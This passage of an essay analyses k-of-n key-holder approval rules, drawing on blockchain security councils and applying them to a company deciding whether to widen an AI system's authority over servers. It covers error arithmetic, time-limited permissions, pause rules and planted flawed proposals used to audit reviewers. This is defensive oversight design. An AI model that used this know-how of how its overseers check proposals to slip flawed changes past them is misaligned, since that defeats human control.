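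A 5-of-5 rule would do slightly better while requiring less diversity, since one key holder free of each cause would be enough to reduce the figure to about 39. But if each key holder independently refuses 5% of sound proposals, a 5-of-5 rule blocks 22.6% of them, compared with 2.3% under the 4-of-5 rule. The company might accept the extra refusals for this decision, because a wrong refusal mainly means that engineers continue to sign off changes. It would probably not accept them for every later extension of the system's authority.

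About 30 of the 47 remaining wrong approvals depend on facts that nobody has, so choosing different key holders cannot prevent them. For instance, the engineers may have been correcting some of the system's proposals for months without recording it, so nobody knows how often the system would have caused harm by itself. More varied key holders can ask for a record of the corrections, but they can't get one if nobody kept it. A software update may also change the system's behaviour after the decision.

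Key holders can reduce the damage from a shared error by granting narrower, temporary permissions. For example, they might let the system change a few unimportant servers for one month, after which the permission lapses unless four of them renew it. Optimism, another rollup, puts a similar time limit on an emergency power. Its foundation can halt the network quickly, but the halt expires after six months, and the foundation needs the security council's approval to repeat it.

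### What the requirements cost

People outside a project usually know less about it. In the 4-of-5 example, two outsiders who each err on 5% of harmful proposals reduce the number that pass from 200 to 20. If they err on 20%, 73 pass. They still help, even though they are wrong four times as often as the others, because they make their mistakes on different proposals. The larger drawback is that if they also refuse 20% of sound proposals, the group blocks 9.0% of sound proposals instead of 2.3%. Training outsiders in the subject would reduce both errors, but training them alongside the insiders could give them the insiders' blind spot.

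Diversity among key holders can reduce or increase wrong refusals, depending on the approval rule. Suppose each of the five key holders refuses 5% of sound proposals, including the same 2% that all of them refuse for the same mistaken reason. The 4-of-5 rule then blocks 2.9% of sound proposals, compared with 2.3% if their refusals are independent. Under this rule, one person's idiosyncratic objection cannot block a proposal. If approval must be unanimous, it can, and making refusals independent raises the blocked share from 16.1% to 22.6%. Organisations that want varied key holders therefore have a reason to allow one dissent, as long as enough key holders are unaffected by each common cause of error.

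Refusing an urgent repair can also be dangerous. Donno imagines a council of 15 that can override software that fails 20% of the time. The chance that at least four members fail is 10%, at least eight 1%, and at least 12 0.1%. If an override needs 12 votes, four failures are enough to block a repair, and the chance of a bad outcome is about 0.1% + 20% × 10%, or 2.1%. If it needs eight votes, the chance is about 1% + 20% × 1%, or 1.2%. The 12-vote rule does worse here because wrong refusals are the larger danger.

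Varied councils are also slow. Arbitrum's, whose members are technically capable, takes at least 24 hours on average to act, which L2BEAT thinks may be too slow in a real emergency. A participant in *Security Council*, a discussion on Optimism's forum, worried that members in many time zones might be asleep when the network needed a repair. Donno, Buterin and L2BEAT suggest letting a small group, or even one member, pause an operation for a limited time, after which the full council decides what to do. Donno also proposes unannounced emergency drills. The pause rule would also suit the company with the AI system, which could let any one key holder suspend the system's authority but require four to restore it.

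Every additional key is one more that someone can lose, steal or force a holder to give up. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a thief needs four keys, but losing two prevents every approval. Key holders in different countries are harder for one government to control, but more governments can then reach at least one of them. L2BEAT reports that attackers often target groups of signers but have not yet compromised the keys of a security council. Different workplaces and devices may have helped, but L2BEAT gives much of the credit to the selection of known, technically capable members.

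The most common failure may be meeting a rule only on paper. In April 2026 the ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed shrinking from 12 members to eight, L2BEAT's minimum, and the network's voters agreed. The proposal removed all four individual members and kept eight companies, including ZKsync's developer, Matter Labs, partly because potential banking customers preferred companies. It also cut monthly pay from $8,000 to $3,000 per member. The council had reasons for the changes, since upgrades had become less frequent, and the smaller council still meets the threshold for emergency upgrades. But the council lost the members who worked under different conditions from the companies, and the remaining members may check less carefully for lower pay.

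L2BEAT has seen the same tendency among the projects it rates. Its *Stage 1 requirements update* reports that some had begun to use small groups of council members to technically meet its conditions, while losing interest in making their software more secure. As a remedy, L2BEAT proposes a test of what would happen if the council permanently stopped acting.

It is easier to count how many members signed a proposal than how many checked it. L2BEAT finds that in most councils at least one person seems to examine each proposal in some depth. This helps if that person speaks up and the others listen. But in a council where nine of 12 members must consent, one objector cannot block a proposal, and L2BEAT's finding does not show how often a second or third member looks closely.

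The company with the AI system should therefore require records that someone can inspect. The two key holders who run their own tests should file the cases and results, and the two who read the settings should file what they found. The company can then submit test proposals with planted flaws to see whether the checks happen. One proposal might have a flaw in the settings that the approval page does not show, and another might have a fault that the briefing leaves out. If all five key holders approve either proposal, the company has found a requirement that is not being followed in practice.
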